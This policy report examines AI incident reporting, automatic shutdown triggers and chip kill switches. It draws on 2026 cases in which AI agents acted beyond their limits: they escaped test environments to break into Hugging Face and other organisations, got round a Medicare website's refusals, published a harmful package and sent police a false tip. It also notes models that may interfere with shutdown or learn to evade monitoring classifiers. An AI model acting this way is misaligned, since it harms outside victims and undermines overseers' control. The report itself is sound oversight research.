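Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services they studied. Part of the gap reflects how new the generative AI services were. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and the monitors have probably improved since 2024. Another part is harder to remove, because in 14.5% of the serious incidents they analysed, the model ran normally but returned something useless or inappropriate. A monitor that counts failed requests would not detect these incidents.

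Some harms can't be detected by a sensor at any single moment. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers may be unable to see harms with widespread effects, and may learn of them only from the people affected. When a hiring program rejects mothers more often than fathers, each rejection looks ordinary. A trigger could compare rejection rates between groups, but only if someone had thought of that comparison beforehand and the program had data on which applicants were mothers.

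A trigger can also measure something that only tends to accompany danger. Limits on computing power are based on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable. Ansari lists ways to get around them, such as improving an existing model with a small amount of extra training or training a new model on a stronger one's answers. A chip licence that counts operations does not distinguish a weather forecast from an attempt to design a pathogen.

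The industry has not agreed on what to measure for security bypasses. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use. A company or regulator could eventually set a threshold on that scale, but experts would have to do the scoring, so it could not trigger a shutdown within seconds.

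A capable model may also interfere with its own shutdown. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its draft share prospectus.

### Dependent services, copies and misuse

Stopping a system also stops whatever depends on it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* notes that the company's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic systems. A lapsed chip licence in a hospital would be dangerous even if it only slowed the chip to 1% of its speed. Finance had the same trouble on a smaller scale on 24 August 2015, when trading in individual American shares and funds paused automatically nearly 1,300 times. Traders could not work out what some funds were worth while the shares inside them were paused, and several funds briefly sold for far less than the value of their holdings.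 A legislator who wants automatic stops should therefore ask operators to list what depends on a system before they choose its safe state.

A shutdown mechanism also stops only the copies it controls. To support its claim that other public models could match what Fable had done, Anthropic tested several on the same software flaws, and less capable ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them too. Blocking Fable therefore removed little that a determined user couldn't get elsewhere. Models with published weights are harder still to shut down, because users can remove a filter from their own copy. Barnett and colleagues expect that preventing the use of such weights would be very difficult, and propose keeping the weights of dangerous models secret or not training those models at all. Chip licences would work even on published models, because they stop the hardware,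 but they wouldn't work on chips that companies have already sold.

Attackers can deliberately trigger a stop to harm the people it protects. Fable's filters check everything the model reads, so someone could hide a paragraph about malware in a web page to switch a competitor's agent to the weaker model. Attackers can also send many slightly different requests to find a threshold. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests partly to discourage this.

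The stakes are much higher at the chip layer. Nvidia calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access and, as researchers discovered, serious flaws. Part of this objection is about secret controls, which doesn't apply to Petrie's design because it would be public. But Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole the authority's private keys could license any chip, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. The proposed defences are backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

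Whoever issues the licences gains power over everyone who needs them. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and doubts that many states would accept it. Some designs would share the power by requiring all or a majority of the governments in a group to approve each licence. If all must approve, any one government can shut down another country's data centres by refusing to sign. A majority rule prevents that, but leaves the minority dependent on countries that may be its rivals.

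## Recent incidents under each design

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers and submitted forms on live websites, mostly during tests. Three groups of these incidents are dated precisely enough to compare what a reporting duty, a stop order and an automatic trigger would each have achieved. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models already applied, but New York's law and the *AI Kill Switch Act* did not, so the deadlines given below for those two are hypothetical.

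### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts models and data for AI developers. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it keeps for internal use. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them in the test. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, and the technical report that OpenAI published in August give most of the dates:

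- **May:** Agents use an internal OpenAI server to send each other messages, which nobody had intended.
- **Early July:** Agents cause an outage on that server.
- **11–13 July:** Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and download four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity.
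- **20 July:** OpenAI tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but Californian officials decided that the event fell below the state's threshold. The *AI Kill Switch Act* might not have covered it either, because the bill excludes structured testing. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the break-in to a new aircraft that falls on bystanders during a test flight. Few people would excuse a manufacturer from reporting such a crash just because the flight was a test, and an exclusion for testing makes as little sense once an agent has reached somebody else's computers.

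Counting from 19 July, a report would have been due on 22 July under New York's 72-hour rule and on 3 August under the fifteen-day rules in California and the federal bill. OpenAI published an account on 21 July, so a first report would have given officials little information that was not already online. Updates, which New York and Illinois allow but do not require, would have been more useful. Perez notes that the first public account described a single system straying in pursuit of its test score. According to reports on 26 August, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

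No official could have ordered a stop during the break-in, because nobody knew which company to order. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders before it knew where they came from. By the time OpenAI recognised its own agents, the intrusion was over, and an order could only have restricted later tests. The EU's powers would have been poorly suited even to that, because they did not yet apply and the research model had never been on the market. Hugging Face's own defences worked fastest but protected only Hugging Face, and OpenAI later identified other outside parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

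An automatic trigger could have ended the run at the first internet connection from an environment that should have had no internet access. It would not have spoiled the test, because it limits where an agent can connect without limiting its hacking skills. The trigger would have had to run on equipment the agents could not reach, since they also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But a trigger that monitored only outside connections would have missed the messages in May, which stayed inside the company. Staff might well have taken the July outage for an ordinary server fault.

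### An Australian government website, June 2026

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Lupa.cz's *AI agent OpenAI pronikl k neveřejným datům na vládním webu* and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) relay what Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and OpenAI have disclosed:

- **18 June:** An OpenAI research team uses an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. A Medicare statistics website repeatedly refuses the agent's requests. The agent finds a way round and opens non-public files.
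- **August:** OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its models' misbehaviour.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a general government mailbox.
- **15 September:** Australia's cyber security centre learns of the email.
- **24 September:** Albanese announces the breach.

The website held statistics, and the government has found no sign that the agent saw personal data, which also makes the event hard to fit into any of the legal definitions. California would not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the agent bypassed a website's restrictions, not its developer's monitoring. A European government in Australia's position would struggle to show serious harm to property or fundamental rights.

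The federal bill comes closer, but its loss-of-control category requires a goal that the developer did not intend, and this agent used unintended means to pursue the goal it was given. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend" while trying to "look up answers". If the lookup was part of a test, the bill's exclusion might also apply.

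Albanese complained most about the delay, but a fifteen-day deadline might not have shortened it. OpenAI has said only that it learned of the access in August, which was at least six weeks after it happened. If it learned on 26 August or later, its email arrived within fifteen days. If it learned on 1 August, a report would have been due on 16 August, still 59 days after the access.

The rest of the delay depended on who received the notice. OpenAI's message went to a mailbox for reports of security flaws and took five days to reach the cyber security centre. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra. A report to California would not have helped much, because the state's permission to share reports does not cover foreign governments. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, had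 warned on 24 July about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. An agent from the same company had got into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, and the directorate would not find out for more than seven weeks.

By September the intrusion was over, so there was nothing left to stop. A trigger that counted refusals might have worked on the day. For example, the program that fetches web pages for an agent could end the task once a single site has refused five requests. This trigger would miss an agent that got in at the first attempt, and it would often end harmless browsing, because websites also refuse requests when a link has expired or a server is busy. The website could also count refusals and block the visitor. Albanese wants the investigation to establish why government systems did not detect the breach.

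### Australia's review

The government ordered an urgent review of the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Press accounts differ on whether this means reporting will become mandatory. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that the government will consider such a requirement.

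Both can be right if the government has accepted recommendations that call for further study. 24 Ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* (2026) supports that reading, reporting that some of the recommendations need more work before they can become law. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". Australia therefore appears to have announced a reporting duty as policy but not yet created it in law.

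UA.News lists six obligations that the government will consider for AI companies. They would have to keep safety controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government promptly of incidents, allow independent assessments, publish their safety frameworks, and respond when standards change. The government would also set up a new AI safety regulator. Ministers will also look at a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from doing harm, and agencies will get guidance on how to escalate incidents.

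A duty like this would have covered the Medicare case, because it would extend to misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents even if nobody was hurt. The guidance for agencies might have saved the five days in September. Neither would have shortened the wait before OpenAI noticed, unless the safety controls included monitoring of agents used internally. The six obligations do not mention an official power to stop a system. The possible offence would give developers a strong reason to monitor their agents, but it might also give a company that has failed to do so a reason to keep quiet.

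### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and has since disclosed several batches of incidents. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a later Anthropic assessment (2026) that added a fourth case, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

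- **January:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.
- **From April:** Three other Claude models break into the systems of three organisations.
- **18 July:** Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.
- **23 July:** Anthropic begins its search and halts all its cybersecurity tests.
- **24 July:** It finds the three break-ins.
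- **27 July:** It notifies the three organisations.
- **30 July:** It tells the public.
- **August:** It finds the January case, which its first search had missed.
- **28 September:** It finds the false tip.
- **7–9 October:** It tells the police, the State Department and the White House, and publishes a report.

The October disclosures included the 20 visa applications. Press accounts agree that a Claude model submitted one in May 2026, but they differ on the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) to August 2026. Anthropic found the forms in late September 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, so its monitoring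 missed the 19 for either a month or more than a year.

In one of the three break-ins, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. In the third, the model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

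No law clearly required Anthropic to report any of these cases. Nobody was injured, so California's main categories do not apply. The EU's AI Office asked for information about the tests, but stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data may not amount to serious harm to property. It is unclear whether the federal bill's exclusion for testing covers the break-ins, because Anthropic and its testing partner believed their environment was controlled, but it had internet access by mistake. The visa forms and the police tip came from tests of ordinary web tasks, so the exclusion would cover them more easily.

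Anthropic would have met a fifteen-day deadline anyway. It published the three break-ins six days after finding them, and it told the Philadelphia police about the tip nine days after finding it. The police still called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic had taken 72 days to find the tip.

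OpenAI's public announcement did more to uncover the break-ins than any of these deadlines could have. Anthropic began its search two days later and had found three cases by the following day. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a state office, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests before any official knew of a reason to stop them. After 21 July, a regulator with the right powers might have gone further and told every developer to suspend such tests until it had checked that they were sealed, much as aviation authorities ground a whole type of aircraft. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would probably not allow this, because it requires a covered incident first, and OpenAI's break-in would not count as an incident at Anthropic.

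Anthropic has since built an automatic trigger, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A classifier watches for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company mostly reviewed samples of its tests afterwards. The classifier would probably have caught all three break-ins, but it would not have caught the visa forms, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model internet access for those tests. In October the company therefore cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably detect such behaviour.

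Some automatic defences worked, but they belonged to outside organisations, not the AI developers. A spam filter caught the homicide tip before investigators saw it, and the public software registry removed the harmful package after about an hour. Developers can't rely on outside defences. One of the systems that ran the package belonged to a security company that scanned packages for malware, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

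### The wait before the deadline starts

| Incident | First known access or submission | Days until the developer knew | Further days until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 | 1 |
| Medicare website | 18 June | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, earliest | April | 85 to 114 | 3 |
| Homicide tip | 18 July | 72 | 9 |
| Visa form of May 2026 | May | 113 to 152 | About 10 |

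Ranges appear where the companies gave only a month or part of a month. In every case, the developer took longer to notice the incident than it then took to tell the victim. The deadlines in the American laws and the federal bill all run from some form of discovery, so they would have affected only the last column. To shorten the whole delay, a law would also need to require monitoring. It should also require the developer to tell the victim, who can change its passwords when an emergency office in California can't. The White House's demand of 9 October covers affected parties.

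### The break-even cost of a false stop

Over a year, an automatic stop is worth having if

Automatic shutdown is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a year exceeds the cost of its false stops, or when (real events a year) × (share caught) × (harm per hour) × (hours saved) > (false trips a year) × (cost of a false stop).

The hours saved are those between the automatic stop and when a person would have stopped the system. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years and does $10 million of harm an hour, and the trigger catches 90% of emergencies, 24 hours before a person would act. The trigger then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × $10 million × 24, or $21.6 million, of harm a year. Dividing that by 0.53 false stops a year, the rate for the once-a-minute sensor, gives about $41 million, so the trigger is worth having if a false stop costs less than that.

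| Change to the assumptions | Harm avoided a year | Break-even cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.6 million | $41 million |
| A person would stop the system an hour after the trigger | $0.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Harm of $1 million an hour | $2.2 million | $4.1 million |
| One emergency in 100 years | $2.2 million | $4.1 million |
| One check a second, so 31.5 false trips a year | $21.6 million | $0.7 million |

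Better reporting can reduce the need for an automatic shutdown trigger. If officials and companies could stop a system within an hour, the break-even cost would fall to a twenty-fourth of its original value, and a trigger that was expensive to trip would no longer be worth having. In 2026 they came nowhere near that speed.

At the hotel group with the misdirected payments, the rule about unfamiliar accounts would have saved about €372,000 over the weekend. If such a case happened once in ten years and the rule caught 90% of them, the rule would break even at about €63,000 per false trip, assuming the same rate of false trips. A false trip there means a few phone calls for a manager.

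The comparison also favours triggers in testing. Anthropic found the three break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. If a trigger had caught all six and wrongly ended one run in a thousand, at $500 per lost run, the 141 false stops would have cost about $70,500. The trigger would have paid for itself if each break-in did more than $23,500 of damage. Investigating a break-in and replacing the stolen credentials could easily cost more.

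However, the formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily. Suppose an attack does $240 million of damage, and a person would stop it after 24 hours. If the damage is spread evenly, a trigger that acts after ten minutes prevents about $238 million of it. If the agent steals the data in the first five minutes, the same trigger prevents nothing. The harmful package that Claude published was available for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not discover the access for more than a thousand hours, although the agent probably did most of the harm on the first day. Multiplying harm per hour by that whole period would greatly overstate a trigger's value. To prevent quick harms, a trigger has to block the action before it happens, as Anthropic's does.

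The formula also leaves out the cost of stopping a system when the alarm is real. If a justified stop costs as much as a false one, the break-even cost falls from $41 million to about $35 million.

False trips are a more serious problem when a stop can injure people. If 1,000 waterworks each had 0.53 false trips a year in their dosing systems, and one false trip in a hundred caused a death because untreated water reached a hospital, about five people would die each year. The same triggers would stop 90 real emergencies a year and might save many more than five lives, but the people who died in false trips would have been in no danger without the trigger. Before weighing those deaths against the lives saved, the designer should look for a safe state, such as handing the dosing over to staff, in which a false trip is much less likely to kill anyone.

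The share of incidents a trigger catches may also fall over time, because a model can learn to avoid a trigger that keeps ending its tasks. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. A company that trained with an unmodified trigger might measure a 90% catch rate in the first month and not know the rate a year later.

The number of real events is probably the least certain figure. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases in which models took problematic steps, most of them with no known harm. A trigger that treated all of these as emergencies would stop systems constantly. If it covered only disasters that cost $10 million an hour, designers would have almost no past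 cases for estimating the rate, and an estimate of one event in ten years could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

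## Combining automatic stops with reporting

American nuclear plants have linked automatic shutdown to compulsory reporting since the 1980s. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as too little cooling water, the protection system pushes control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds. This shutdown, called a trip, needs no human approval, and operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

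### Reactor trips

Section 50.72 of the federal nuclear rules, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires a plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours after a running reactor trips. This applies even if the trip was false, unless it was part of a planned test. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any behaviour its staff do not understand. In a serious emergency, it must also switch on a data link to the NRC within an hour.

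Section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensee event report system*, requires a written report within 60 days. The report must give the cause of each failure (if known), the safety systems that started automatically or by hand, the planned repairs, and any earlier similar events at the plant.

Plants must also report some events in which nothing tripped. They have four hours to report an event that should have set off the emergency cooling, whether or not it did, and eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safe shutdown.

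Engineers use the reports to work out which trips were avoidable. If a false reading from one sensor tripped a reactor, the plant can replace the sensor or require two sensors to agree before a trip, and other plants can make the same change before they have a similar trip. For *Initiating Event Rates* (2023), which covers 1988 to 2022, engineers with plant experience read the reports and sorted the unplanned trips into categories.

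The average reactor used to trip several times a year and now trips less than once, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which credits this kind of analysis with part of the fall. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 779 trips since 2011, including 315 that operators started by hand. The worst year was 2013, with 69 trips among about 100 reactors. The reports don't explain the whole fall, because a trip can cost more than a million dollars a day and plants would have wanted fewer of them anyway.

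Counting trips across the whole industry achieved less. In 2016 NRC staff recommended ending a programme that compared yearly totals with a baseline, noting that it had never led to regulatory action. The reports seem to be most useful when read individually.

A close reading of the records can also show that an automatic stop did not work. On 25 February 1983, the Salem plant in New Jersey sent an automatic trip signal, but the breakers that should have released the control rods did not open. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. In response, the NRC required plants to have a procedure for analysing every unplanned shutdown before they restart.

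### The federal practices of October 2026

For AI, the nearest equivalent is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published these ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. They are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

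The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and break the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require harm, so it covers far more than the state laws do. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies should write a policy for defined scenarios, enforce it automatically, and be able to terminate an agent quickly. The later practices cover evidence, restarting and reporting.

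The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, so each company has to devise its own. Neither definition depends on whether a system stopped, so an automatic shutdown is not by itself a reason to report. Both definitions also exclude actions that an attacker caused through hidden instructions, because those actions count as instructed. A company can rarely rule out an attack in the first few minutes, so the definitions would not work as the test for an immediate report.

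A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's practices focus on the laboratories, although about half of the recently disclosed incidents reached outsiders. The recommended monitoring also omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. A token may still work after the company has shut down the agent, and the laboratory can revoke only the tokens it controls.

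### From the trip to the restart

Perez found that none of the forty instruments in his survey fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. A combined procedure would have to cover all three. Suppose agents from one provider set the chlorine dose at 1,000 waterworks, and a separate program refuses any dose more than 50% above the past week's average. One night an agent requests a dose 80% above that average, and the program refuses it.

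| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The program refuses and keeps the previous dose |
| 02:11 | The agent tries again; the program cuts it off from the pumps and hands dosing to the night staff |
| 02:11 | The program freezes the agent and copies its logs to separate storage |
| 02:12 | An alarm sounds in the control room, and the first report goes to the hub |
| By 06:00 | An engineer reviews the stop |
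| Day 3 | The agent restarts after tests |
| By day 30 | The provider sends a written report and any change to the trigger |

The human review comes after the stop because agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of this risk.

An automatic stop can start with a small restriction or halt everything at once. A small restriction causes less disruption if it is triggered by mistake. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. But an agent blocked one way may try another, and isolating one machine may not be enough when the agent uses several connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. It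 makes sense to start small when the danger lies in a single action, and to go straight to a full halt if the agent interferes with its monitor. The designer should make this choice before deployment. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan by then, since it can take weeks to find the cause of a failure.

The provider must also decide whether to pause the other 999 agents. The federal practices include pausing similar agents, which is right if a bad update caused the trouble but very disruptive if the cause was one sensor. A rule can use the timing of trips to tell these cases apart. The 1,000 installations would have about 530 false trips a year at the once-a-minute sensor's rate of 0.53 each. By chance, a false trip will be followed by another within an hour about 31 times a year, but by two more within the hour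 only about once a year. Pausing every agent after three trips in an hour would therefore cause about one unnecessary general halt a year, and would still catch a faulty update that trips dozens of plants at once.

Terminating an agent is the surest way to end the danger, but it may destroy the agent's working memory. Freezing the agent preserves the evidence if it has really lost its connections. The choice is more urgent in the single-use computing environments that the federal practices favour, because deleting the environment may also delete the evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should keep the weights, intermediate versions from training, network logs and the actions that a safeguard rejected. The rejected actions are the most useful for correcting a trigger because they show what it blocked.

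The company must also decide how long to keep the logs. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, and logs are typically kept for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. A company could keep the logs of stopped agents until the authority closes the case and delete other logs on its usual schedule.

**Telling users.** The provider can notify the waterworks at once and explain the cause later. Early notice lets the night staff take over, and a vague first message does little harm if it states what has stopped and what to do. South Korea now requires certain online providers to notify users without delay when a service is down for at least two hours, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), but a waterworks would need notice within a minute or two. Programs that depend on the agent also need an explicit error signal.

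After an automatic stop, either a person or the program can send the first report. A person can check the report and remove confidential material before sending it, but may also delay it by hesitating or consulting a lawyer. If the program sends the report, the authority learns of the stop within minutes.

Besides the basic facts of any first report, the automatic message should give the trigger, the measured value and the action taken, but no log excerpts. The company can supply the rest in stages. The hub would need to accept reports directly from companies' systems, which the EU's cybersecurity platform could not do in October 2026.

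Full halts and withdrawn permissions deserve individual reports, while the far more numerous blocked answers can go into a quarterly total. The 1,000 waterworks would send about 620 individual reports a year, few enough for someone to read them all. The nuclear industry has also argued about how much to report. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC stopped requiring some reports of events with little safety significance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, petitioned in 2018 to end immediate notification for all non-emergency events. In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC agreed to consider the change, but the four-hour rule was still in place in July 2026.

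The company needs a deadline for human review of an automatic stop and a rule for what happens if nobody meets it. If the system stays stopped, the company has a strong reason to review quickly, but night staff at a waterworks, for example, may have to dose chemicals by hand until the review is done. If the system restarts by itself, a dangerous agent may get its controls back before anyone has reviewed it. Automatic resumption suits a spending cap on an office assistant but would be reckless at a waterworks. The deadline should be shorter than the time people can safely do the work without the system.

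The reviewer shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. The federal practices call for people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the agent's.

**Restart conditions.** A company can restart a system once it works again, or only after showing that the same failure would now trigger a stop. The shorter test is reasonable after a false trip. After a real one, the federal practices set out a longer list:

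- rebuild the system from versions that the company has verified
- fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record who decided to restart and what risk remains

Replaying an incident is difficult because the same model may act differently the next time. Engineers can instead feed the recorded actions to the monitor and check that it trips, which tests the safeguard whatever the model does. If the incident happened during training, under the practices the recovery must also not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Returning to a version from before the incident is the cautious choice, but it loses the training done since.

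The agencies would let the company's senior leadership decide whether to restart. An outside authority would be less tempted to hurry, but it would know the system less well and could cause delays if it had to approve 620 restarts a year. Companies could instead need its approval only after injuries or repeated trips. Returning a system to service in stages, as with Fable 5, limits the damage if the approval was a mistake.

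**Changing the trigger.** At the waterworks, the engineer finds that heavy rain has muddied the river. Dirty water needs more chlorine, so the agent was right and the trip was false. The provider could raise the limit from 50% to 100%, which is quick but would also allow a dangerous dose on a dry day. It could instead base the trigger on the chlorine left in the water after treatment, which takes longer to install but tracks the danger better. If the provider raised the limit after every false trip, the trigger would eventually become useless, because missed emergencies, which would prompt it to lower the limit, are much rarer. The provider should therefore test any new trigger against records of every real emergency it knows of before adopting it.

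### Drills and near misses

A stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once in ten years on average. If the company tests the stop once a year and repairs any fault it finds, a fault will go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the stop will be broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. If the company never tests the stop, it will be broken for an average of about 37% of the first ten years.

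A live drill trips the real system, so the waterworks would run it at one plant at a time, with staff ready to take over. The drill should include the automatic report, marked as a test. Nuclear plants can likewise use the NRC's emergency data link in drills. Discussion exercises, like those described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, are safer and show whether people know whom to call, but they can't reveal a disconnected switch. The first live test would have shown that Knight Capital's limit was not connected to its trading system.

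The federal practices call for drills and for both people and AI systems to try to defeat the controls. AI systems should try this only where they could not harm critical systems if they went beyond their task.

Between drills, near-miss reports can reveal problems with an automatic stop. The useful reports describe cases where the monitor was down, the halt came late, or someone stopped the system before the automatic trigger did. Salem shows why successful manual stops should be included, since reviewers should always ask whether the automatic stop would have worked. The federal practices encourage companies to voluntarily share near misses with NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, so a monitor failure could itself be a reason to halt.

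### Loose triggers

If every automatic stop produces a report, companies may avoid reports by setting their triggers to trip less often. Suppose a trigger trips 40 times a year and each trip costs the company $20,000 in staff time. A trigger that trips only ten times would save the company $600,000 a year, while much of the added danger would fall on other people.

The NRC has faced similar incentives. Plants report their unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months, and the regulator uses the figure to decide how closely to supervise them, according to its *Supporting statement for Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators*. The NRC (2000) announced a trial of changes to this measure to reduce its "unintended consequences". One plausible consequence is that operators hesitate to trip a reactor manually because they know trips are counted.

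Reducing the burden of reporting would help. An automatic message takes almost no effort to send, and the law could bar fines for a trip that the company reported on time. Regulators should also avoid ranking companies by their number of trips, which would punish those with sensitive triggers. But companies would still have a reason to make their triggers less sensitive, because false trips annoy customers whether or not anybody reports them.

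A company should face harsher consequences for a missed stop than for a false one. Under a rule like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for emergency cooling, it would have to report any event that should have triggered an automatic stop, along with the trigger's settings and recent changes. This works only if someone discovers the event, so auditors would also need to search the logs for missed stops.

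Regulators could also control the settings. Reactor trip limits are part of a plant's licence, and the NRC must approve any change. Prior approval would be too slow for most AI filters, which companies may need to tighten within hours of an attack. An AI company could instead notify the hub of every change and explain it, and seek approval only before loosening a trigger that protects people's lives.

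The hub could then spot many loose triggers. If a company's trips fell from 40 to 10 a year while its agents did as much work and tried just as often to exceed their limits, an official could ask to see what had changed.
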